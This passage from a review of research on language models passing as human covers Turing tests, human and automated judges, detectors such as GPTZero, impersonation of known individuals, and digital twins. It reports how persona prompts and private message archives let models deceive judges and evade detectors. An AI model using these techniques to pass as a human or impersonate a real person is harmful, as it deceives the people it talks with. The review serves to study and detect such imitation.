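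The experiment doesn't show whether the group setting caused these mistakes, because nobody questioned the same agents one at a time. It also had only 17 participants, 13 of whom worked or studied in computing. Larger models with better persona prompts might have been harder to detect, although participants' accuracy was not clearly related to model size among the four models tested.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) examines a simpler group case. People read finished discussions and tried to pick the human one over one generated by a language model. Their success depended on which model had written the discussion, and Llama 3 seemed to produce the more human-like ones. Length had no significant overall effect, although the researchers had expected longer discussions to be easier to identify. Success rose with length up to a point and then fell.

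### Adding a voice

Machines have done much worse in speech. For *Human or Machine?*, volunteers held short conversations in English or Chinese with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. The researchers told some of the systems to play a human role, such as the speaker's mother, and discarded recordings in which a system revealed what it was. They then collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 listeners, who heard recordings of about a minute or less and could not ask questions.

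Listeners judged the nine systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The difference between the two human scores is a reason to compare a system only with people speaking the same language.

The researchers also had text-to-speech programs read out scripts, some of which were slightly edited versions of real conversations. Listeners found these recordings less human than real speech, so an artificial voice could reveal a machine even when a person had supplied most of the words. But the recordings seemed more human to them than most of the nine systems did, which suggests that the systems also had trouble behaving naturally in conversation.

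Raters who scored the recordings in more detail marked the systems almost as high as humans for logical coherence and for remembering earlier parts of the conversation. The systems did worse on rhythm, intonation, hesitation and emotional expression. Most of these flaws would not show in a typed transcript, so a reader would see mainly what the systems did best.

Listeners in the speech test received points for accuracy and could see their position on a public leaderboard. Critics of the text experiments had complained that interrogators had no such incentive. But every listener had the same incentive, so the test can't show how much the incentive improved their accuracy. In the Finnish test, participants could win one of four €50 gift cards in a raffle, and the researchers didn't test the effect of a reward either.

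The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. In Jones and Bergen's text experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a significant difference. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking GPT-5's written answer, but no better at picking the human one. Experience with AI seems to help most when the machine still has flaws that users have learned to recognise.

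## Practised readers and automated judges

Most of the interrogators in these experiments had no special skill in recognising machines. Giving the same kind of text to a better judge can show whether they overlooked signs of a machine. If that judge succeeds, the text must contain some difference between human and machine writing, though it could be as trivial as the use of commas.

### Readers with and without practice

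Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied ordinary readers before ChatGPT made machine-written text common. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions like those people write for employers, hosts or dating sites, and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. They were right 50% to 52% of the time.

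Participants tended to take first-person pronouns, contractions such as "I'm" and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but language models use all of these too. Once the researchers knew which cues people relied on, they could select machine-written descriptions that participants judged to be human more often than descriptions by real people. GPT-4.5 later achieved a similar result in conversation, but in this study the researchers deliberately exploited the misleading cues.

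Practised readers do far better. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human or AI and explain their decisions. The machine-written articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and o1. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. These readers had no special training or feedback, and they remained accurate when the researchers had the models paraphrase their text or try to make it sound more human.

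A majority vote is more accurate than a typical voter. If five readers were each right 90% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right 99% of the time. Even so, the result means the human and machine articles hardly overlapped. The readers relied heavily on words that language models overuse, and also noticed excessive formality and a lack of originality.

Other studies of written answers fall between these extremes. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) found that people could tell whether a human or a machine had written an open-ended questionnaire answer 76% of the time. They also cite an experiment in which readers recognised only 40% of machine-written answers and 54% of human ones. In a German study described in the Nautilus article *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots,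 Even When We Know Better* (2026), ten people read self-descriptions by 70 humans and seven chatbots, and identified the source correctly about 83% of the time. The chatbots' texts tended to be longer and more stilted. The readers did worse when the researchers matched the texts for length, so part of their success had come from a difference that a developer could easily remove.

#### Why articles are easier than chat

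An article gives the reader hundreds of words, so even weak clues can add up. In the five-minute games, a typical conversation had eight messages, only about half of them from the witness. A word that ChatGPT favours may never come up in four short replies. Articles also call for the careful, formal prose that language models produce by default, whereas the persona prompts specified casual writing with mistakes. An expert who recognises a machine by its polished sentences therefore has fewer clues when the machine writes in slang.

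In a chat, unlike with an article, the interrogator can ask questions that the machine handles badly. But interrogators mostly made small talk, so they often didn't use this advantage. The near-perfect score on articles therefore doesn't show that the same readers would have recognised GPT-4.5 in conversation.

#### How practice might help

Frequent users of ChatGPT see many texts that they know it wrote, which may be why they learn to recognise patterns in its writing without formal training. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of this in their experiments with short written answers. When picking out GPT-5's answers, more frequent chatbot users made better use of punctuation and typing errors. Unlike other people, they did not tend to associate long answers with AI, a habit that had worked for GPT-4.

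None of these studies assigned people to practise, so the frequent users may have been more attentive readers to begin with. Repetition alone doesn't seem to improve accuracy. In another experiment, fifty students each judged fifty Turing-test transcripts without learning whether they were right, and they were no more accurate at the end than at the beginning. Their knowledge of language models and experience with them made no significant difference either.

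### Reading a conversation without taking part

Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, mainly tested whether judges do better when they question the witness themselves. They compared students who had done so with others who only read the transcripts, an arrangement they call a *displaced* Turing test. They also ran an *inverted* test, in which GPT-4o judged the same transcripts.

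The transcripts came from 616 two-party games, 395 of them with machines. Most of the machines were GPT-4o with different prompts, including the slangy persona that students had judged human 77% of the time. ELIZA served as a manipulation check. Fifty other students gave 2,500 verdicts, about four per transcript.

Students who had asked the questions were right 64% of the time, and those who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group's earlier displaced test, in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, had found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations, which weakens the gap as evidence that asking questions helps. The newer study is also inconclusive, because its margin of error includes an advantage of more than ten points.

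The readers judged the slangy version of GPT-4o to be human 84% of the time, significantly more often than they judged real people to be human (73%). They recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they were paying attention. A machine that passes as human to the person it is talking to can evidently pass to onlookers as well. Rathi and colleagues point out that this matters on social media, where many more people read an exchange than take part in it.

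#### GPT-4o as a judge

GPT-4o was right about only 49% of the transcripts, significantly less than either group of students. Rathi and colleagues conclude that it was less sensitive than people to the difference between human and machine behaviour. But GPT-4o also answered "human" 81% of the time, and nearly two-thirds of the witnesses were machines, so any judge with that habit would have scored badly. Separating the two kinds of witness changes the comparison:

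| Judge | Machines called machines | People called machines | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 60% | 29% | 64% | 0.81 |
| Students who read the transcripts | 53% | 27% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, reading the transcripts | 25% | 8% | 49% | 0.73 |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, puts GPT-4o level with the students who read the same transcripts. Its accuracy was low largely because it called too few witnesses machines. A judge who called every witness a machine would have matched the students' 64%, so that figure alone doesn't show that they could tell people from machines.

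But GPT-4o could detect only the easier machines. It recognised ELIZA 84% of the time, but judged the slangy version of itself to be human 95% of the time, more often than it did real people (92%). Like the students, it often gave an informal tone as a reason for judging a witness human.

### Language models as questioners

GPT-4o could only read what other people had asked, but in *When machines judge humanness*, researchers from Université Paris Cité let language models question hidden witnesses themselves. The seven questioners, which included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could each ask up to ten questions. Each questioned the same 20 human volunteers, which made 140 tests with people. Each also questioned all seven models twice, first when the witness had a brief instruction to behave like a human and then when it had a detailed character to play, which made 98 tests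 with machines.

According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the detailed character was a 21-year-old runner who played jazz trumpet and might make typing errors. The questioners never caught a machine playing this role. They caught three of the 49 machines that had only the brief instruction, because those three gave overly neat, structured answers. The detailed instructions removed that sign. The Hungarian news site Qubit reports in *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* that they also brought the average answer to 39 words, almost the same as the volunteers' 38.

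The questioners recognised 123 of the 140 people (88%) but failed to recognise 95 of the 98 machines (97%). They called almost everyone human, so the 88% reflects their readiness to believe a witness rather than skill at identifying people. A program that always answered "human" would have recognised all 140 people. Similarly, GPT-4o recognised 92% of people because it rarely called anyone a machine.

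The questioners were slightly more suspicious of people than of machines, giving the machines an average probability of 0.88 of being human and the volunteers 0.78. They may have noticed a real difference and misread it, as GPT-4 did when it judged longer answers to be human. The small number of volunteers limits the evidence for this. Each volunteer met all seven questioners, so three unusual people could account for all 17 mistakes about humans.

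As questioners, ChatGPT asked mainly about emotions and relationships, Claude about reasoning, and Mistral's model about hobbies. None of these strategies worked. The most common reasons for a verdict were that the witness's personality seemed authentic or its emotions seemed genuine, qualities that a language model can easily describe.

These results show only that models from the spring and summer of 2025 were poor at this task. The witnesses' answers may still have contained signs of a machine, because nobody gave the same answers to practised human readers or to a statistical detector.

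### Better judges on the three-party transcripts

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave automated judges the conversations from the five-minute three-party games, including those with GPT-4.5. They kept 557 pairs with enough dialogue. For each pair, the judge read one conversation with a person and one with a machine, and had to pick the person. The original interrogators had correctly identified the person in 55% of these pairs.

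In this paired format, a readiness to answer "human" couldn't affect the scores, but that alone didn't make language models good judges. An old version of GPT-4 scored 48%, and GPT-3.5 scored 40%, which is significantly worse than guessing. Newer models did much better, though mainly when the machine witness had no persona:

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
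|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The rates imply that 271 of the pairs included a persona. Opus 4.6 judged 160 of them correctly, so it was probably doing slightly better than guessing. The interrogators got as many of those pairs wrong as Opus 4.6 got right. The persona prompt therefore misled the strongest language models as well as people, though it didn't push the models below chance.

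More reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 improved from 64% to 68% with it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63% to 58%. Longer conversations didn't consistently make the machine easier to identify either.

#### A statistical detector

GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, was the most accurate judge. It picked the right witness in 89% of pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages, and a persona prompt made little difference to its performance.

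Hager and colleagues classify GPTZero as a statistical detector. Such programs use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Text from a language model tends to consist of high-probability words, while people more often choose unlikely ones. A persona can change a witness's tone, spelling and life story without removing this pattern. That would explain why GPTZero detected machines that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 missed.

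The open-source program DetectGPT uses the same idea in a different way. It makes many slightly reworded versions of a passage and calculates

log p(original passage) − average log p(reworded versions),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. If a machine wrote the passage, most changes should replace a likely word with a less likely one, so the result should be large. In a person's writing, a change is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. DetectGPT scored only 46% on the three-party transcripts, no better than guessing. The researchers had used a very small language model to calculate the probabilities, and the witnesses' short messages may have given it little to measure. Its failure is no more evidence that the messages were alike than the interrogators' failure was.

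GPTZero's success settles that issue for this set of conversations. By the inequality for paired texts, the interrogators' 55% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.05 between human and machine conversations, while GPTZero's 89% implies at least about 0.54. GPTZero was also right 77% of the time when it classified each witness separately, which implies almost the same minimum distance, 0.55. These figures are only a rough guide for live games, but the witnesses' messages clearly contained much more information about their source than the interrogators used.

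The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interrogators, who had to think of questions, type them and decide within five minutes, while the automated judges could work from the finished transcripts. The automated judges were also newer than the machines they were judging, and may have been trained on text by those machines. Hager and colleagues caution that the same judges might do worse against the latest models. Everyday conversations might also contain fewer clues, because the interrogators had been trying to expose the machine.

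#### What the detectors noticed

The benchmark doesn't show which differences mattered most. Hager and colleagues analysed the judges' errors in more detail, but withheld the results so that developers couldn't tune their models to the test.

They did publish a check with two simple classifiers that they trained on other pairs from the same collection. One used only how often each word appeared in the witness's messages and scored 47%, which suggests that vocabulary alone was not enough to identify the machines. The other, DistilBERT, is a small language model that takes account of word order and context, and it scored 78%. But DistilBERT also saw the interrogators' messages, so it could have learned from their reactions to strange answers.

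A detector's score can't measure how bad an imitation is. GPTZero identified the language models about nine times out of ten, but it was right in only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, which is compatible with guessing. ELIZA was the worst imitation of a person in the collection, and both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. Its replies consist of sentences that a programmer wrote and fragments of what the user typed, so they lack the word patterns of a language model. A developer who chose the imitation that GPTZero detected least often would therefore have chosen ELIZA.

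The opposite mistake is also possible. GPTZero might detect a model of human behaviour that predicts people's decisions perfectly but phrases them like a machine. The phrasing wouldn't matter to someone who only needed to know whether Maria would work on Saturday.

### Differences that a judge finds, and differences that matter

In the written-answer experiments by Zhao and colleagues, people and GPT-5 judged explanations of short stories involving something like a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding. GPT-5 was much better than people at telling its own answers from human ones. Its d′ was 2.09 when asked to pick the AI's answer and 2.01 when asked to pick the human's, while people scored below 0.8 on both tasks. GPT-5 was close to the maximum possible d′ of about 2.56, a limit that results from the researchers' method of calculation and the small number of verdicts on each pair.

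This also partly answers the objection that automated judges succeed only against older machines, since GPT-5 was judging text that GPT-5 had written. But it may be better at recognising its own writing, and nobody had instructed it to make that writing pass as a person's.

GPT-5 relied mainly on the right features. It associated dense punctuation and repetition with AI, and typing errors with people. But its explanations sometimes reversed the direction of a cue. For example, they cited detail as a sign of AI, although its choices treated detail as a sign of a person. People's explanations matched their choices better. A developer who wants to know what is wrong with an imitation therefore can't simply rely on an automated judge's explanations, even if its choices are accurate.

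These features have little to do with what the answers meant. The researchers kept only answers that showed a full understanding of the story, so that judges couldn't identify the source from a mistake. GPT-5 could still detect a difference between two equally correct answers.

But choosing the answers this way also removed a more important difference. In the first set, 295 of 400 human answers were fully correct (74%), compared with 119 of GPT-4's 120. In the second, all 120 of GPT-5's answers were correct. A writer who used either model to predict how readers would understand an ironic remark would expect almost everyone to understand it, when perhaps a quarter would not. No single answer would reveal this error, because many people would also answer correctly. The writer would notice it only by comparing many of the model's answers with those of real readers. The commas that helped GPT-5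 identify the machine would not affect the prediction.

Neither model had been told to answer as an average reader, so these figures don't show how badly they would do with that instruction, but they do show that a judge may detect a harmless difference and miss a serious error. The German study of self-descriptions found both kinds of difference. The chatbots wrote more, which is mostly a matter of style, but they also described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. A researcher who used them in place of survey respondents would get a distorted picture of human personality.

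### Imitating replies on social media

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) measures style and meaning separately in the same imitations. The researchers had nine open language models write replies in place of real users on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and compared these with the users' own replies. They tried five ways to make the models more lifelike, including training them further on people's posts and showing them examples of a user's style.

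Even after this tuning, trained classifiers could tell the models' replies from real ones 70% to 80% of the time, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026). If the classifiers saw equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between single model replies and single real ones was at least 0.4 to 0.6. If a classifier was right about each reply 75% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over nine replies from the same account could be right 95% of the time.

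The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was not clearly better at imitating people than much smaller models. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions generally sounded more human than those that had, perhaps because this training teaches a model the helpful, orderly manner of an assistant. Imitations were most convincing on X and least convincing on Reddit, where conversational norms vary more.

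The tuning helped the models match features such as sentence length and word count, but differences in emotional tone remained. Tone matters more than punctuation because social scientists use language models to simulate survey respondents and public reactions. If a model's replies are milder than real people's, a simulated audience will seem less angry about a policy than the public would be. The classifiers' accuracy doesn't measure the size of that error, because it reflects all the differences between the two sets of replies, not just those in emotional tone.

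The study's most important result for human models is that making replies harder for the classifiers to detect also made them less similar in meaning to the user's real reply. The replies closest in meaning were easier to recognise as machine-written. Letting a model choose its words more randomly also made its replies harder to detect but moved them further from the original meaning.

In the nurse example, a model might produce "Unfortunately, I am unable to work on Saturday because of a family wedding." This sounds like a machine but correctly predicts that Maria will decline. A version tuned to escape detection might wrongly predict that she will agree, in words that sound more like a nurse's, such as "ok but you owe me one".

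The measure of meaning has limits, because a reply that differs from the one a person wrote might still be something they would say on another day. But this applies equally to replies that are easy and hard to detect, so it doesn't explain why the hard-to-detect ones were further from the originals. In these experiments, a developer who chose the model that classifiers found hardest to recognise would tend to get one that was worse at predicting what a user had to say.

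## Imitating one known person, and checking the predictions

GPT-4.5 played an invented 19-year-old, whom no interrogator could know. Imitating a real person is a harder test if the judge knows what that person would say.

Suppose the nurse Maria refuses 95% of requests to work on a Saturday because she looks after her children then, while a human model of her copies nurses in general and refuses 60%. A judge who knows only how nurses behave can't tell the model's decisions from a nurse's. A colleague who knows Maria's habits can guess that each acceptance came from the model and each refusal from Maria, and will be right 67.5% of the time after a single reply. The colleague does better because they compare the same replies with Maria's behaviour instead of with that of nurses in general.

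Friends know some things about a person and not others, so whether they detect an imitation depends on whether the test lets them use what they know.

### The Personal Imitation Game

*Who are you?* describes the Personal Imitation Game, a three-party test for players who know one another. The interrogator shares a chat room with the *target*, who behaves naturally, and an *impersonator*, who pretends to be the target. The three discuss how to handle an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant on the roof of a skyscraper or a bomb in a museum. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator decides which of the other two is the real target. If the interrogator is right, the two of them share a $10 prize; otherwise the impersonator gets it.

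The researchers first ran the game with people only. Ten groups of three played 30 rounds, and interrogators identified the target in 17 of them (57%). They did little better than guessing, although the members of each group knew each other well.

The rules explain some of this. Players were not allowed to ask personal questions unrelated to the topic, or they would lose the prize, because a question such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have ended the game at once. Such questions are also the most likely to expose a machine. The shared room also helped impersonators, who could read the target's messages and copy them.

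Groups whose members knew each other better weren't clearly better at identifying the target either. The closest group never identified the target, while the next two closest groups always did. A close friend may be good at recognising the target, but the imitator in such a group is also a close friend and so will be good at imitating them.

#### How the researchers built the machine

The machine imitated the paper's lead author. He collected 434,085 messages sent between 2013 and 2024, from 4,637 conversations on six platforms, including family chats and dating apps. He had written 39% of the messages. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography.

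The researchers put this material into the prompts of an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than training a model on it. Each time someone posted in the game, the software searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar in meaning to the current chat. It then sent Gemini those passages, the chat, the personality scores, the writing profile and the autobiography. Old messages made up about 25,000 of the 31,000 tokens (short chunks of text) in a typical prompt. The researchers instructed Gemini to write as the author would, but never mentioned an interrogator or a contest.

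The software waited at least ten seconds before replying and displayed the text at the speed of a person typing. A reply took about 25 seconds in total, close to the human median of 26.

#### The results with the machine

A second study involved ten pairs of the author's friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years. The researchers told them about the machine only afterwards. In one round, the machine took the author's place while one friend impersonated him and the other tried to pick the real author. In a later round, each friend chatted separately with the author and the machine.

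| Choice facing the interrogator | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A real person or a friend imitating them | Chose the real person in 17 of 30 rounds (57%) | 39% to 73% |
| The machine or a friend, both imitating the author | Chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds (70%) | 40% to 89% |
| The author or the machine | Chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds (65%) | 43% to 82% |

None of these results differs significantly from 50%, so they don't establish that the machine imitates the author better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell it from him. In the head-to-head rounds, interrogators would have needed 15 correct choices out of 20 to do significantly better than chance. Even if their true accuracy were 65%, they would have reached 15 in only about a quarter of such experiments.

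The game also allows the comparison Turing proposed in 1950, between a machine and a human impersonator. Against the real person, human impersonators won 13 of 30 rounds (43%) and the machine won 7 of 20 (35%). The eight-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 27 points, and the two studies had different players, so the results don't show whether the humans or the machine were better at impersonation.

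In the head-to-head rounds, the author had to answer two chats at once, which may have made him act less like himself, but the interrogators had already read the machine's messages in the earlier round. The author also designed the study and invited his own friends. He didn't test a version of the machine without his personal data, so it isn't clear how much the archive contributed.

#### What his friends noticed

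When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Friends mainly noticed that the machine overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis and opened three messages in the same format with "Yo bruh". One friend noticed that it used "let's gooooo" too early, since the author usually saves that phrase for the end of a conversation.

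Other mistakes concerned the author's behaviour. One friend called the player incompetent and got no response, though he thought the author would have pushed back. Gemini's instructions told it to stay on topic, which may have made it less likely to argue. Gemini also rarely used facts about the author's life, even when they were in the archive. One interrogator recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. Gemini was given the same exchange but did not take the chance to mention the city.

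A stranger would probably have missed the early "let's gooooo" and seen nothing odd when the player ignored an insult. But topics such as how to rescue an elephant gave even long-time friends few chances to use what they knew about him.

### Chatting with a supposed friend

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested imitations of twelve people with 114 judges, nearly all of whom already knew the person being imitated. In each two-party test, the judge chatted for three minutes with either that person or a machine imitating them, then said which it was. Some chats started from a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. The researchers asked judges to talk naturally but didn't stop them from asking searching questions.

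The researchers tried two ways of making a model write like someone. They gave large commercial models a sample of the person's chats in the prompt. They also *fine-tuned* a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which means that they trained it further on the person's own messages. All but one of the systems in this table could also look up memories extracted from the message history:

| Witness | Judged to be the real person |
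|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama, largest training set, no memories | 42% |
| Llama, largest training set | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Judges accepted the real person as genuine 26 percentage points more often than the best machine imitation, with an interval of about 15 to 37. If half the chats had been with each, judges would have been right 63% of the time (d′ of about 0.68). They could therefore tell the two apart better than chance, but they still accepted the imitation as genuine in more than four chats out of ten.

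GPT-4o's 5% is far below the 77% it achieved when Jones and Bergen had it play a slangy young stranger. The two figures come from different tests, and the 5% came from prompting the model with a sample of someone's chats, while the 77% came from a prompt that researchers had chosen for its success. But the gap shows that a high score in a general Turing test guarantees little about how well a model can imitate a particular person. Shi and colleagues found that the prompted models were usually too polished and enthusiastic to pass for the person the judge knew. The fine-tuned models sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject abruptly.

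Access to memories seemed to help on personal topics. On a scale from 1 to 7, judges rated the largest Llama version 4.17 for humanness with memories and 3.50 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The real people scored 5.05. On general topics, memories seemed to hurt slightly, partly because the model inserted remembered details into chats where they didn't belong.

Judges were significantly better at spotting the imitation if they often exchanged messages with the person or had more experience of AI. Closeness alone was not a significant predictor, and friends and even siblings did poorly if they rarely texted the person.

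Questions about recent events or the person's surroundings reliably exposed the machines. In the experiments with GPT-4.5, questions about the weather had been among the least useful, but Jones and Bergen had put recent news in the prompt. A developer can easily supply missing news, and its absence is weak evidence of how well the machine models the person.

### Acquaintances and strangers judging the same replies

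To separate the effect of the judges' knowledge from the effect of the machine's quality, a study must show both groups the same imitations. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this using about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The study used five methods to imitate the volunteer, all based on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B. Judges saw the volunteer's own reply to a question mixed with the five imitations and ranked all six by how likely each was to come from the volunteer.

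Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. Five others were strangers who knew only basic facts such as the volunteer's education and work history. The 60 questions covered everyday chat, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and personal views, such as whether facts or opinions matter more in the news.

The acquaintances put the real reply first more often than any imitation, and significantly preferred it to the best imitation. But the strangers significantly preferred one imitation's replies to the volunteer's own.

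The imitation that strangers preferred was among those that did worst with acquaintances. It looked up relevant old messages but had no fine-tuning on the volunteer's writing. Asked whether it preferred big cities or small ones, it leaned towards big cities but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. The volunteer simply chose big cities, for the chance to meet all kinds of people. A balanced answer sounds reasonable from almost anyone, which may be why it appeals to someone who doesn't know the person. A developer who relied on strangers to choose among the five methods could have picked one of the worst imitations of the volunteer.

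Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter. Looking up old messages helped most with opinions, because it kept the machine consistent with what the volunteer had said before. The acquaintances preferred systems that combined both methods.

This is the most direct evidence that familiarity matters, but it comes from one volunteer and twelve judges. The statistical tests treat rankings by the same judge as independent, so their very small probabilities (about 1 in 20 million for the strangers' preference) overstate the certainty. The judges also read single replies and could not ask follow-up questions.

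### Experts and ordinary readers judging a philosopher

Familiarity can also come from reading someone's work. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the writings of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

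According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 425 people took part. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, and people with no background in philosophy scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes the experts as doing better than chance but less well than expected.

The experts' 51% is well above the 20% expected from guessing, because this test offered five choices where most Turing tests offer two. In the model behind d′, a judge who picks correctly from five options 51% of the time would be right about 77% of the time with two. The experts could see a substantial difference that ordinary readers missed.

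Even so, the experts chose an answer Dennett hadn't written about half the time. They couldn't ask him or the machine to explain an answer, so they had to rely on their overall sense of his views and prose. GPT-3 is far weaker than current language models. The systems that imitated private individuals also used small or older models, so the acquaintances' advantage might be smaller against a newer one.

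### Checking the answers directly

Researchers can measure a model's errors without a judge by comparing its answers with the real person's answers to the same questions. This suits *digital twins*, which are models built from one person's data to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made the largest such comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They registered their methods and measurements in advance and ran 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

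The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave each person's answers to the language model GPT-4.1 and asked it to complete the new studies as that person. They then compared the model's answers with the person's own.

One measure, accuracy, is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The other measure is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated across people for each outcome. It shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who also did.

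| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Random answers score 0.629, so the twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only a modest improvement. The model scores little more than 0.01 lower when it knows nothing about the person. The person's 500-plus answers therefore did almost nothing to bring the twins closer to the right number, though they helped somewhat with ranking people.

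#### What a correlation of 0.20 means for one answer

Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 nurses whether they will work on Saturday, and 400 accept. Their digital twins also accept 400 times, and the correlation between the nurses' answers and the twins' answers is 0.20. The answers then divide as follows:

| | Nurse accepts | Nurse refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Twin accepts | 208 | 192 |
| Twin refuses | 192 | 408 |

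The twins match their nurses in 616 cases, or 61.6% of the time. Predicting that every nurse will refuse would be right 60% of the time, without a model. The chance that Maria will accept rises from 40% to 52% if her twin accepts and falls to 32% if it refuses, so the manager learns something from the twin, but not enough to fill in the rota.

The same holds for answers on a scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a twin with a correlation of 0.20 can at best reduce the typical error to 1.47 points. If Maria's twin scores higher than a colleague's twin, Maria has about a 56% chance of scoring higher than the colleague.

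The twins and the nurses have the same totals in this example, so the errors appear only when someone compares each twin with its own nurse.

In practice the twins didn't match the totals either. The average twin answer was about a third of a standard deviation from the average human answer. Peng and colleagues point out that surveying roughly ten people would estimate the average with a similar error.

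#### Could anything have done better?

The twins' correlation of 0.20 is far below a perfect 1, partly because people's answers to a single question are hard to predict by any method. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method, on the same personal data and on up to 650 other people's real answers to the question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which used no other people's answers to the question, did about as well as XGBoost did with 180 people's answers. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the limits of what 500 survey answers can reveal about a person.

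Changing the language model didn't help much. The researchers tried others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation any version reached was 0.23.

#### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five systematic ways in which the twins differed from people.

The twins' answers varied less from one another than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252).

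The twins also relied on stereotypes. A twin's answers were even closer to those of a model given only the person's demographic facts (0.132), as if the other information about the person had little effect.

The imitations tended to be more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits.

The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people can be trusted, and they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.

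Lastly, the twins were too rational and knew too much. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not. They also failed to reproduce some well-known irrational habits, such as letting an unattractive extra option influence a choice between two others. But when an experiment was famous, they showed the expected human bias, probably because the published result was in the model's training data. For example, they showed a strong tendency to stay with a default option in a classic experiment, but didn't show it in a new one.

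A friend could notice some of these errors in conversation, for example if a twin stated a fact the person would never know. Reduced variety is much harder to spot, because it is visible only when many twins are compared.

### The 85% figure for interview-based agents

A widely quoted result seems to contradict all this. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported that its digital twins reproduced people's survey answers with 85% *normalised accuracy*. To make the twins, the researchers had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate the person.

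The test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. People don't always answer such questions consistently, so participants took the survey again two weeks later. Park and colleagues divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% = 0.85.

The twins therefore chose the same answer as the person 69% of the time, not 85%. Dividing by how often the person's own answers match is reasonable, because nobody should expect a model to predict random changes of mind. But the result isn't a share of correct answers, and it can exceed 1. If someone answers "yes" with a probability of 90% each time, two of their answers match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always says "yes" matches their answer 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82, or about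 1.10.

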